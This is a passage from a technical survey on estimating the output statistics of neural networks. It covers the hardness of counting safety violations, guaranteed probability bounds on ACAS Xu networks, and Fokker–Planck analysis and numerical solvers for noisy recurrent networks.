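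Marzari and colleagues proved that this problem is #P-complete. They started from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The clause "a or b or not c" has the value 0 if a = b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 for the other seven combinations. The network adds up the clause values, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds. The inputs that produce this sum are therefore the satisfying assignments, and counting them is a standard #P-complete problem.

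Their exact algorithm works with any verifier, a program that determines whether a box of inputs contains a violation. The algorithm runs the verifier twice on each box, once to look for an unsafe input and once to look for a safe one. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. Once every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes to get the count. For a small example network with two inputs, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points were unsafe.

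On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, the exact count took 196 to 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs and the same hidden layers, it had not finished after 24 hours. It also reached the 24-hour limit on all 34 networks tested from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

Marzari and colleagues therefore added an approximate method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the input box so that sampled violations fall about equally on both sides, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining box is small enough, it counts exactly and scales the result up. Repeating this 350 times gave intervals that contain the true rate with at least 99% confidence. On the ACAS Xu networks the intervals were 2.8 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each. Plain sampling is faster and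 more precise. For a two-input network with a violation rate of 55%, CountingProVe took 34 minutes and returned an interval 3.4 points wide. A million random runs of a network of this size take seconds at most, and would give the rate to within about 0.13 points at the same confidence.

### What the hardness results leave open

The reductions need extremely precise answers. If one more subset gives an equal split, the mean of the ReLU counting network changes by 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 inputs. Few applications need that precision, and sampling cannot reach it. If the output always lies between 0 and 1, about 26,500 random runs are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

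Small probabilities are harder to estimate when the error must be small *relative* to the true value. An estimate that is always within 10% of the true probability is 0 only when that probability is 0, so it would determine whether a network has any unsafe input, which is an NP-complete problem. Suppose a network has 50 binary inputs and exactly one of its 2⁵⁰ input vectors is unsafe. The violation rate is then about 10⁻¹⁵. An estimate of 0 is accurate to within 0.001 but misses the only violation, and random sampling would need about 10¹⁵ runs to find it.

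#P-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. It means that no fast algorithm handles *every* network, and the networks in the proofs have weights chosen to encode a counting problem. Training or random initialisation need not produce such weights, and Wu and colleagues have fast estimators for wide networks with random weights. But one cannot assume that a little randomness makes a hard network easy. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), yes/no verification can stay hard after a random perturbation of the network's parameters, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. That result concerns whether any bad input exists, not averages over inputs.

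Some models have a structure that makes the mean easy to compute. In a decision tree, each input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a path is a product of simple factors, and the mean is a sum over the leaves. Van den Broeck and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees among the easy cases. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends fast computation of a variant of the SHAP scores to inputs from a hidden Markov model, which depend on each other through an unobserved sequence of states. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its mean, so a fast method for the scores also gives the mean. For sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks, computing the scores is NP-hard even with independent inputs.

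### Guaranteed bounds in place of exact values

An interval that certainly contains the true value is a third kind of answer, between an exact value and a random estimate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes an algorithm that computes such intervals for probabilities. The algorithm cuts the input space into boxes and bounds the output on each box. If the output is certainly inside the set of interest, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If the output is certainly outside, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1. It cuts undecided boxes further, beginning with the most probable ones.

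The ReLU example shows how this works. Its output is y = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1), and the probability that y exceeds 0.6 is 0.1096. The simplest way to bound an output is interval arithmetic, which passes the smallest and largest possible values through the network one operation at a time. On the box from −1 to 1, both first-layer outputs lie between 0 and 1. Their sum minus 1 then lies between −1 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives only 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. In fact y is 0 on the whole box, but the calculation ignores that the two units are never active together. If one cuts the box at 0, one of the units is off on each half, and both halves give y = 0. Further cuts, made symmetrically on both sides, narrow the bounds:

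| New cuts at | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0 | 0.3173 |
| ±2 | 0.0455 | 0.3173 |
| ±1.5 | 0.0455 | 0.1336 |
| ±1.75 | 0.0801 | 0.1336 |
| ±1.625 | 0.1042 | 0.1336 |

The same boxes also bound the mean of any output with a finite range. Weighting the smallest possible output on each box by the box's probability and summing gives a lower bound, and the same sum with the largest possible outputs gives an upper bound.

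For real networks, Boetius and colleagues replace interval arithmetic by CROWN, a method that bounds the output between linear functions of the input and is usually tighter. They proved that the bounds are valid whenever the program stops, and that with suitable rules for choosing boxes and cuts they converge to the true probability. For three ACAS Xu networks, they compared their bounds on the violation rate with the results of ProVe_SLR, a later exact counter that does finish:

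| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

Boetius and colleagues ran their program on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, but used the reported times for the exact counter, which ran on faster hardware. Network 4,9 shows the difference between additive and relative accuracy. After an hour the bounds are only 0.21 percentage points apart, but the upper bound is still more than three times the lower one.

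The number of inputs affects the running time much more than the size of the network. On income classifiers trained on US census data, each with ten hidden units, the method determined whether a fairness property held in under 30 minutes for up to seven inputs, but did not finish within an hour for eight. With four inputs, the running time hardly changed between ten hidden units and 10,000. Boetius and colleagues warn that the larger networks may not have learned a more complicated boundary between the two classes, and so would be no harder to analyse.

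Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, treat Gaussian inputs and choose the cuts more carefully. They fit a regression tree to sampled inputs whose outputs lie near the edge of the safe set, so that the cuts follow this edge and large boxes remain elsewhere. The probability of a box aligned with the Gaussian is a product of one-dimensional terms. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safe output differed by 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool limited to ReLU networks, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and usually took longer. Halving the longest side of each box did not finish within two hours on any of the nine, though this is a simpler method than the one Boetius and colleagues recommend. The regression-tree method also works for tanh networks,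 where it left gaps of 0.014 to 0.078 after 1 to 22 minutes.

A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs was harder. For four combinations of network and safety property, the gaps were 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65 after 13 to 34 seconds. Li and colleagues stopped refining once no undecided box had a probability above 0.001, so a gap of 0.65 means that at least 650 boxes remained undecided. They note that the method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. Halving the range of each of the nine inputs once gives 512 boxes.

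## The Fokker–Planck equation of a noisy network and the cases it solves

The state x of a noisy dynamical network has a probability density p(x, t) that changes with time. Write the network as

dx = f(x) dt + G dB,  with drift f(x) = −x + W h(x) + b.

The Fokker–Planck equation of a noisy network is a partial differential equation for the probability density p of the network's state. Solving it from a known density at one time gives, in principle, the density at every later time, and with it every mean, covariance and higher-order statistic.

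### Deriving the equation

Over a short time ε the state moves from x to x + Δ, with Δ = ε f(x) + √ε G ζ, where ζ is a vector of fresh standard normal numbers. Take any smooth function g(x) that vanishes far from the origin and expand it to second order:

g(x + Δ) ≈ g(x) + Σᵢ Δᵢ ∂g/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The noise has mean zero, so for a given x the average of Δᵢ is ε fᵢ(x). The average of ΔᵢΔⱼ is ε Dᵢⱼ plus a term of order ε², where D = GGᵀ is the diffusion. Ordinary calculus would drop the second-order term. Here it has to stay, because a noise step has size √ε and its square is as large as the drift step. Averaging over x too, dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero gives

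d/dt E[g(x)] = E[Σᵢ fᵢ ∂g/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ].

Both averages are integrals against p. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from g to p, and since the result holds for every g, the density must satisfy

∂p/∂t = −Σᵢ ∂(fᵢ p)/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ ∂²p/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, derives the equation for neural networks in nearly the same way, but uses an infinitely narrow spike in place of g. Adriaan Fokker published a form of the equation in 1914, in a paper on electric dipoles rotating in a radiation field, and Max Planck followed in 1917. Andrey Kolmogorov found it independently in 1931, and mathematicians often call it the Kolmogorov forward equation.

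### What the terms do

For a single neuron, D is a number and the equation takes the form

∂p/∂t = −∂J/∂x,  J = f p − (D/2) ∂p/∂x.

J is the *probability current*, the rate at which probability flows past the point x towards larger values. Integrating from a to c shows that the probability of finding the state between these points changes at the rate J(a) − J(c), which is inflow minus outflow. Probability is therefore conserved, and the equation is a continuity equation, like the one for the mass of a flowing liquid.

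The drift contributes f p to the current, the local density times the speed, just as the number of cars passing a bridge each hour is the number per kilometre times their speed. The noise contributes −(D/2) ∂p/∂x. Random steps go left and right equally often, but more of them start on the crowded side, so the net flow runs from high density to low. In the tanh example, dx = (−x + 2 tanh x) dt + 2 dB, a neuron that starts at x = 1 has a drift of 0.523, and D is 4. After a time of 0.01 the density is close to a Gaussian with mean 1.005 and standard deviation 0.2, so at first the noise spreads the density far more than the drift shifts it.

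The Fokker–Planck equation is linear in p even though the network is nonlinear, because the function h enters only through f(x), which is a known coefficient at each point x. Any mixture of two solutions is therefore also a solution. For example, if a neuron starts at +2 or −2 with equal probability, its density at every later time is the average of the densities for the two starting points. The equation for the mean, by contrast, contains the unknown average E[h(x)].

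Barreiro and Ly (2018), in *A Practical Approximation Method for Firing Rate Models of Coupled Neural Networks*, write the equation for a network with time constants and correlated noise, and remark that it contains all the statistics of the state and of anything computed from it. For any function g, the average E[g(x)] is the integral of g(x) p(x, t) over x. At each time, the unknown density p is a function of as many variables as there are neurons. A computer can store it on a grid for two neurons, but solving the equation numerically for a hundred neurons needs quite different methods.

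### Steady states

In a stationary distribution, ∂p/∂t = 0, so the probability current into every small region equals the current out of it, but the current need not be zero. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives a simple example with constant drift on a ring. Adapted to an oscillator whose phase advances at a steady rate v with some noise, the example has a uniform stationary density, 1/L for a ring of length L, and a constant current of v/L around the ring. A system with one variable on an infinite line cannot have such a current, because the stationary current is the same at every point and must vanish far away, where the probability density falls to zero.

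A stationary distribution need not exist. Coolen notes that without drift the density spreads without limit. A particle that sinks at a constant rate in an infinitely deep column has no stationary distribution either. In a network, the term −x pulls the state back towards the origin, and if h is bounded, as tanh is, this pull dominates for large enough x, whatever the weights. But if a neuron excites itself through a ReLU with a weight above 1, its state can grow indefinitely.

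### Linear networks

If h(x) = x, the drift becomes −Ax + b with A = I − W, where I is the identity matrix, and the network is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Each small time step then applies an affine map and adds Gaussian noise, so a state that starts Gaussian stays Gaussian, and its mean and covariance determine the whole density.

The stationary mean μ is the point where the drift vanishes, Aμ = b. For the covariance C, let z be the deviation of the state from its mean. One step takes z to z − εAz + √ε G ζ, and so takes C to

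C − ε(AC + CAᵀ) + εD,

up to terms of order ε². In the steady state the change must be zero:

AC + CAᵀ = D.

This is the *Lyapunov equation*. Physicists also call it a Sylvester equation, as in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025). If all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts, meaning that deviations from the mean die out when there is no noise, the process converges to its stationary Gaussian and the Lyapunov equation has exactly one solution. The equation is a set of N(N + 1)/2 linear equations for the entries of C. Standard matrix routines solve it in a number of steps proportional to N³, so solving it for a thousand neurons takes seconds.

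As an example, let neuron 1 drive neuron 2 with weight 1, with no connection back, and give each neuron independent noise √2 dB. Then D = 2I, and A has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). If C has variances a and d and covariance c, the Lyapunov equation reads

2a = 2,  2c − a = 0,  2d − 2c = 2,

with the solution a = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 1.5. Neuron 2 would have a variance of 1 from its own noise, and the input from neuron 1 adds 0.5. The correlation between the two is 0.41.

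Without any connections the equation decouples into one line per pair, and Barreiro and Ly give the result for neurons with time constants τⱼ and τₖ, noise amplitudes σⱼ and σₖ and noise correlation cⱼₖ:

Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = cⱼₖ σⱼσₖ / (τⱼ + τₖ).

Neuron j has variance σⱼ²/(2τⱼ). For time constants of 1 and 4, the correlation between the neurons is 0.8 times the correlation of their noise. The slower neuron averages over a longer stretch of the past, so the two partly respond to different noise.

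### The current in a linear network

Although the density of the two-neuron example no longer changes, probability keeps moving. Dividing the current by the density gives the average velocity of the probability at each point. For a Gaussian with mean zero it is (½DC⁻¹ − A)x, which here works out as

v₁ = 0.2x₁ − 0.4x₂,  v₂ = 0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂.

The velocity is (0.2, 0.6) at the point (1, 0) and (−0.4, −0.2) at (0, 1), so the flow turns anticlockwise. It follows the ellipses of constant density and completes one turn in about 14 time units. This direction fits the tendency of neuron 1 to rise first and neuron 2 to follow. Individual noisy paths do not rotate cleanly, but they go round anticlockwise more often than clockwise.

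A system whose stationary current is zero everywhere satisfies *detailed balance*, which means that it makes every move as often as the reverse move. A linear network does this exactly when AD is symmetric. Two neurons that excite each other with the same weight, 0.5, and receive independent noise √2 dB satisfy this condition. Their variances are 1.33, their covariance is 0.67, and the current is zero. If one neuron receives twice the noise variance of the other, AD is no longer symmetric and probability circulates even though the weights are equal. *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2018) states that a generic Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with several variables is irreversible, meaning that it violates detailed balance.

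For linear networks, the density is Gaussian with or without a probability current, and the Lyapunov equation gives its covariance in both cases.

### One neuron, exactly

With one neuron on an infinite line the current must be zero, and setting J = 0 leaves an ordinary differential equation, f p = (D/2) dp/dx. Dividing by p turns the right-hand side into the derivative of ln p, and integrating gives

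p(x) ∝ exp((2/D) ∫₀ˣ f(u) du).

This holds for any nonlinear drift for which the right-hand side has a finite integral. For example, a neuron with drift −x + ½ ReLU(x) and noise √2 dB has a density proportional to exp(−x²/2) for negative x and exp(−x²/4) for positive x. The density joins halves of two different Gaussians at zero, and its mean is 0.3305.

In the tanh example f(x) = −x + 2 tanh x and D = 4. The integral of tanh is ln cosh, where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, so

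p(x) ∝ exp(−x²/4 + ln cosh x) = e^(−x²/4) cosh x.

Writing out the cosh produces two exponentials, with exponents −x²/4 + x and −x²/4 − x. The first equals 1 − (x − 2)²/4 and the second 1 − (x + 2)²/4. The stationary density is therefore an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means +2 and −2 and variance 2 each:

p(x) = [e^(−(x−2)²/4) + e^(−(x+2)²/4)] / (4√π).

The mean is 0 by symmetry. The variance is the variance within each Gaussian plus the variance of the two means, 2 + 4 = 6. The third cumulant is 0, and the fourth is 76 − 3 × 36 = −32, so the distribution is far from Gaussian. The neuron's output is its rate tanh x, whose variance is E[tanh² x]. This integral has no simple formula, but it is one-dimensional, and a few dozen evaluations of the integrand give 0.769.

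Without noise, the neuron would come to rest at one of the two nonzero solutions of x = 2 tanh x, about ±1.915. The density peaks at these two points because the derivative of ln p is proportional to the drift. Between the peaks, the density falls only to 72% of its peak value, at x = 0. The noise regularly carries the neuron from one side to the other, so wherever it starts, it eventually spends half of its time on each side.

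The example has a simple answer because of the chosen noise level. With noise σ dB, the density is proportional to exp(−x²/σ²) (cosh x)^(4/σ²), which is a finite mixture of Gaussians whenever 4/σ² is a whole number. For σ = 1, the mixture has five Gaussians with means −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with variance ½. The two outermost carry 80% of the weight, the total variance is 3.85, and the density at the minimum between the two peaks is 27% of its peak value. When 4/σ² is not a whole number, the variance takes one numerical integral, which is still easy to compute.

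### Drift that comes from a potential

The zero-current method carries over to many neurons if each component of the drift is minus the derivative of one common function U(x), called a *potential*, and every neuron receives independent noise of the same strength, so that D = σ²I. The state then behaves like a ball that rolls downhill on the landscape U while random kicks disturb it. Setting every component of the current to zero gives

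p(x) ∝ exp(−2U(x)/σ²).

Coolen cites a theorem that, in this case, the right-hand side is the only stationary density if its integral is finite. The system then converges to it from every starting density that does not spread too widely.

Networks with the drift −x + Wᵀh(Wx) belong here. Such a network uses every weight twice, once to send signals from the neurons to a set of K intermediate units and once, transposed, to send the results back. If H is an integral of h, the potential is

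U(x) = |x|²/2 − Σₖ H((Wx)ₖ).

Differentiating the sum with respect to xᵢ gives Σₖ Wₖᵢ h((Wx)ₖ), which is the i-th entry of Wᵀh(Wx), as it should be.

This gives the shape of the density in one line, but the moments are a different matter. The formula has an unknown constant in front, and the constant, the mean and the covariance are all integrals over N dimensions. For h = tanh and noise √2 dB, the integrals come out as a sum:

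p(x) ∝ e^(−|x|²/2) Πₖ cosh((Wx)ₖ).

Expanding the K factors gives 2ᴷ terms, one for each assignment of signs, +1 or −1, to the K intermediate units. For a sign vector s, the term is a Gaussian with mean Wᵀs, covariance I and a weight proportional to exp(|Wᵀs|²/2). After a change of scale, the tanh example is the smallest case, with one neuron, one intermediate unit and two terms.

For K = 100 the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, and the equal-split problem shows that there is no general way around them. Take whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ with an even total, collect them in a vector k, and choose the weights

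W = λI − kkᵀ/|k|²,  λ = (1 + β|k|²)/2.

Then |Wᵀs|² is a constant minus β(s·k)². The signs divide the numbers into two groups, and s·k is the difference between the groups' sums, so it is zero for an equal split and at least 2 in size otherwise. If β is large, equal splits take almost all of the weight whenever there are any. The variance of the weighted sum k·x is |k|² + (λ − 1)² E[(s·k)²], where the average is over the weighted terms. With β = 5, the numbers 1, 5 and 6, which have an equal split, give a variance of 66, while 2, 3 and 7, which have none, give 95,543. A fast method for finding the stationary covariance of every network of this kind, even to within a factor of ten, would therefore decide whether any list of numbers has an equal split, which is an NP-complete problem. So knowing the density in closed form up to a constant does not make the output statistics easy to compute.

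### The gradient test

A drift can be minus the gradient of a potential only if

∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

for every pair of neurons and every state, because the order of differentiation does not matter for the second derivatives of U. For the standard network, fᵢ = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ h(xⱼ) + bᵢ, the test becomes

Wᵢⱼ h′(xⱼ) = Wⱼᵢ h′(xᵢ).

Suppose h is tanh. When the two neurons have the same value, the slopes are equal and the condition reduces to Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ. But the condition must hold in all states. Two neurons that excite each other with weight 1 meet it when x₁ = x₂, but at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 1. The condition can hold in every state only if h is linear, so that its slope is the same everywhere, or the weights are zero. Coolen did this calculation for tanh networks and concluded that connected neurons always violate detailed balance, even with symmetric weights.

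Modellers also use a second form of the network, which applies h after the weighted sum. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023) treats the two side by side, interpreting x as a membrane potential in the standard form and as a firing rate, if h is never negative, in the other. Leaving out the biases and writing y = Wx, the three drifts compare as follows:

| Drift | Condition for a potential | Does it hold for nonlinear h? |
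|---|---|---|
| −x + W h(x) | Wᵢⱼ h′(xⱼ) = Wⱼᵢ h′(xᵢ) | Not for coupled neurons |
| −x + h(Wx) | Wᵢⱼ h′(yᵢ) = Wⱼᵢ h′(yⱼ) | Only in special cases, such as neurons that all receive the same input |
| −x + Wᵀh(Wx) | Wᵀ times a diagonal matrix times W must be symmetric | Always |

Brains do not even have symmetric weights. According to Dale's law, which *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes as an organising principle of neural tissue, a neuron either excites all of its targets or inhibits all of them. So if an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, the two weights have opposite signs.

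Coolen's argument assumes independent noise of equal strength. If the noise is correlated, the test applies to D⁻¹f instead of f, and a coupled nonlinear network can pass it. When the weights equal the noise covariance, W = D, we have D⁻¹f = −D⁻¹x + h(x) + D⁻¹b, which passes. The density is then proportional to exp(−xᵀD⁻¹x + 2Σᵢ H(xᵢ) + 2bᵀD⁻¹x), as long as this has a finite integral. But nothing in a typical network would make the weights match the noise covariance exactly.

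### Energy functions are not potentials

Readers who know Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, may object that these do have an energy function. For symmetric W it is

E(x) = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ h(xᵢ)h(xⱼ) + Σᵢ [xᵢh(xᵢ) − H(xᵢ)],

and without noise the network always moves in a direction that lowers it. It is tempting to put E in place of U in the formula for the density. But differentiating E gives

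∂E/∂xᵢ = −h′(xᵢ) fᵢ(x),

with an extra factor h′(xᵢ) that differs from neuron to neuron. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026) derives this factor step by step, and *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) describes the result as a gradient flow in a geometry that depends on the activation function. The factor is harmless without noise, since it is positive and the energy still goes down. Equal noise on all neurons does not follow that geometry.

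In the tanh example with W = 2, the substitution gives a function that is not a probability density. The energy E = −tanh²x + x tanh x − ln cosh x levels off at ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31 for large |x|, so exp(−E/2) does not fall towards zero and its integral is infinite. The true density falls off like a Gaussian.

Symmetric couplings are enough for detailed balance in another neural model that Coolen analyses, a set of oscillators with phases φᵢ and drift Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ). The derivative of fᵢ with respect to φⱼ is Jᵢⱼ cos(φⱼ − φᵢ), which stays the same when i and j are swapped because cosine is even. If the oscillators also have natural frequencies ωᵢ, the drift still passes the gradient test, but the potential contains −Σᵢ ωᵢφᵢ, which does not return to its old value after a full turn. Detailed balance therefore fails for the same reason as on the ring with constant drift.

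### Steady states with circulating probability

When the test fails, one can still split the drift of any network with a stationary density into two parts:

f = ½ D ∇ln p + J/p.

The first part pushes the state towards higher density, and the second makes it circulate. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (2021) describes the function −ln p as a landscape and the current as a flow around the states. *Non-equilibrium landscape and flux reveal the stability-flexibility-energy tradeoff in working memory* uses the same framework. The framework is useful for describing a network, but it does not help to find p, because drawing the landscape requires p. *An optimization-based equilibrium measure describes non-equilibrium steady state dynamics* (2024) states that the analytic form of the potential −ln p is unknown for recurrent networks with asymmetric couplings.

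Circulation alone does not make a nonlinear system unsolvable. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the stochastic Hopf oscillator, a point in the plane at distance r from the origin that the drift (1 − r²)x pulls towards the circle r = 1, while a second term turns it at the rate ω. The turning moves probability only along circles, on which the density is constant, and so it leaves the density unchanged:

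p(x) ∝ exp((r² − r⁴/2)/σ²).

For σ = 1, this makes r² a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1, restricted to positive values. Each coordinate has variance 0.644 whatever ω is. In an ordinary network, the circulation seldom follows the contours of constant density as it does here.

How much the current matters for the statistics depends on the network. Coolen's sequel, *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks II. Dynamics*, examines a detailed-balance law that links a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a small push. For relatively simple networks that settle into a steady state, violations of this law vanish as the number of neurons grows. This is reassuring for large uniform populations, but we can infer little from it about a circuit of ten neurons with strong, specific connections.

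A network whose signals run in one direction always violates detailed balance, since no weight has a partner. Some of its moments are nevertheless exact. Let neuron 1 follow dx₁ = −x₁ dt + √2 dB₁, as in the linear example, but let it drive neuron 2 through a ReLU:

dx₂ = (−x₂ + ReLU(x₁)) dt + √2 dB₂.

Neuron 1 is a standard normal variable at every time, so the mean of x₂ is 0.3989. For the variance, one needs the covariance of ReLU(x₁) with its own value a time τ earlier. Both values come from standard normal variables with correlation e^(−τ), so this is the covariance K(ρ) of two ReLUs with correlation ρ = e^(−τ), for which the pairwise formula for static networks holds. Neuron 2 averages its past input with weights that decay exponentially, and working this out gives

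Var x₂ = 1 + ∫₀¹ K(ρ) dρ = 1 + (5π/8 − 1)/(2π) = 1.1533.

If the connection were linear, K(ρ) would be ρ and the formula would give 1.5, as the Lyapunov equation does. The calculation works because the neuron in front of the ReLU is Gaussian. It fails if neuron 2 drives a third neuron through another ReLU, because x₂ contains a running average of a ReLU's output and is not Gaussian. The same failure occurs at the second layer of a static network. Ma and colleagues reach this limit too in layered noisy networks, where they compute the mean and covariance of the linear first layer exactly and approximate from there on.

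## Solving the Fokker–Planck equation numerically in many dimensions

Most noisy networks have no formula for their density, so one has to solve the Fokker–Planck equation numerically. The standard method is to build a grid with, say, 100 points along each neuron's range, store the density at every grid point, and replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring points. Three neurons need 10⁶ values, or 8 megabytes. Five need 10¹⁰ values, or 80 gigabytes, and ten need 10²⁰, or 800 million terabytes. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

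A coarser grid does not rescue the method. Eleven points per neuron, at −10, −8, …, 10, would cut ten neurons to 2.6 × 10¹⁰ values. Try this spacing on the tanh example, dx = (−x + 2 tanh x) dt + 2 dB. A common scheme sets the current between two neighbouring points to zero, using the average of their densities for the drift and their difference for the noise. For a spacing s, and with f the drift halfway between the points, this gives

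p(next point) / p(point) = (4 + sf) / (4 − sf).

Between x = 4 and x = 6 the drift is −3, so the computed density at 6 is −0.2 times the density at 4, while the true ratio is 0.05. Better schemes guarantee positive values, but they still need the grid.

A density must be positive everywhere and integrate to one. The second condition is hard to enforce because the integral has one dimension per neuron. The stationary equation does not set the normalization, since any multiple of a solution is also a solution. Even p = 0 satisfies it, so a program that only reduces the error in the equation can return zero.

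The density also becomes tiny in many dimensions. At a typical point of a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶², far below the smallest positive number in the single-precision format that most neural networks use. Its logarithm, about −142, is well within that format's range.

### Neural networks in place of the grid

Recent solvers represent the density with a neural network that maps a state x to p(x) or ln p(x). The number of weights need not grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Moving all terms of the Fokker–Planck equation to one side gives the *residual*, which is zero everywhere for the exact density. Training reduces the average squared residual at sampled points. Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives in the residual.

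*Computing the Invariant Distribution of Randomly Perturbed Dynamical Systems Using Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the main idea of the earlier methods and instead proposes training networks to split the drift into a part that follows the gradient of ln p and a part that circulates. Other solvers train a network to approximate the gradient of ln p itself, known as the *score*. The score doesn't depend on the unknown constant in front of the density, because ln(cp) and ln p differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient.

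### Adaptive probability flow residual minimisation

Wu and Liao (2025), in *Adaptive Probability Flow Residual Minimization for High-Dimensional Fokker-Planck Equations*, start from the average velocity of the probability, which is the current divided by the density:

v = f − ½D∇ln p.

If particles start with the noisy system's density and move at this velocity without noise, their density matches the noisy system's at every later time. For example, take a neuron with dx = −x dt + √2 dB that starts with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.2. The initial velocity is 1.8 at x = 3.2 and −7.8 at x = 2.8. The particles spread apart, as noise would spread them on average, while their centre moves towards zero.

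The velocity depends on the unknown density, so the method has to find both together. It is called A-PFRM for short, and one round of training goes as follows:

1. A neural network u(x, t) outputs a velocity for every state and time.
2. For a state x at time t, the program follows u backwards to the starting point x₀, where the density p₀ is known. Along the way it adds up the divergence of u, the sum of the derivatives ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the flow spreads out. The log-density is then ln p(x, t) = ln p₀(x₀) − ∫₀ᵗ ∇·u ds.
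3. Automatic differentiation gives the gradient of this log-density.
4. The program puts the gradient into the formula for v and subtracts the result from u. The difference is the residual.
5. An optimiser changes the weights of u to make the average squared residual smaller.

If the residual is zero everywhere, the density from step 2 solves the Fokker–Planck equation. This density is always positive and integrates to one, because moving particles neither creates nor destroys them. The residual contains no second derivatives of the density.

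Computing the divergence exactly in N dimensions takes N backward passes through the network. For large N, Wu and Liao estimate it using a random vector ε whose entries are +1 or −1. They compute εᵀMε, where M is the matrix of derivatives, which takes a single backward pass and equals the divergence on average. If M has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the divergence is 5, and the estimate is 6 or 4 with equal probability.

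The choice of training points also matters, because a point drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional box from −13 to 13 has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴¹ of having all its coordinates between −5 and 5. Wu and Liao start with uniform points and gradually replace 80% of them with points generated by the current flow, so that most of the training happens where the density is large. They prove that the residual at the generated points bounds the distance between the computed and the true density, though the bound is loose when the density has well-separated peaks.

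### How well it works, and on what

Wu and Liao measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/p̂) under the true density p, where p̂ is the computed density. They divide this divergence by the entropy, the average of −ln p. The table compares their method with tKRnet, an earlier solver built from invertible networks. All A-PFRM runs used one RTX 5090 graphics processor.

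| Test | Dimensions | A-PFRM error | A-PFRM time | tKRnet error | tKRnet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 1 | 0.00033 | 31 min | 0.050 | 96 min |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck with rotation | 2 | 0.000057 | 82 min | 0.0097 | 171 min |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, two-peaked start | 2 | 0.0044 | 83 min | 0.0057 | 214 min |
| Brownian motion, changing noise | 12 | 0.00015 | 205 min | 0.159 | 63 h |
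| Geometric Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 12 | 0.00011 | 137 min | 0.130 | 55 h |
| Geometric Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 100 | 0.0019 | 47 min | not run | – |

The 100-dimensional run is faster than the 12-dimensional one because only the larger run uses the random estimate of the divergence. Its error of 0.0019 looks small because it is relative to an entropy that grows with the dimension. A 100-dimensional standard normal has an entropy of 142. For a density with that entropy, an error of 0.0019 is as large as if all 100 variances were wrong by about 10%.

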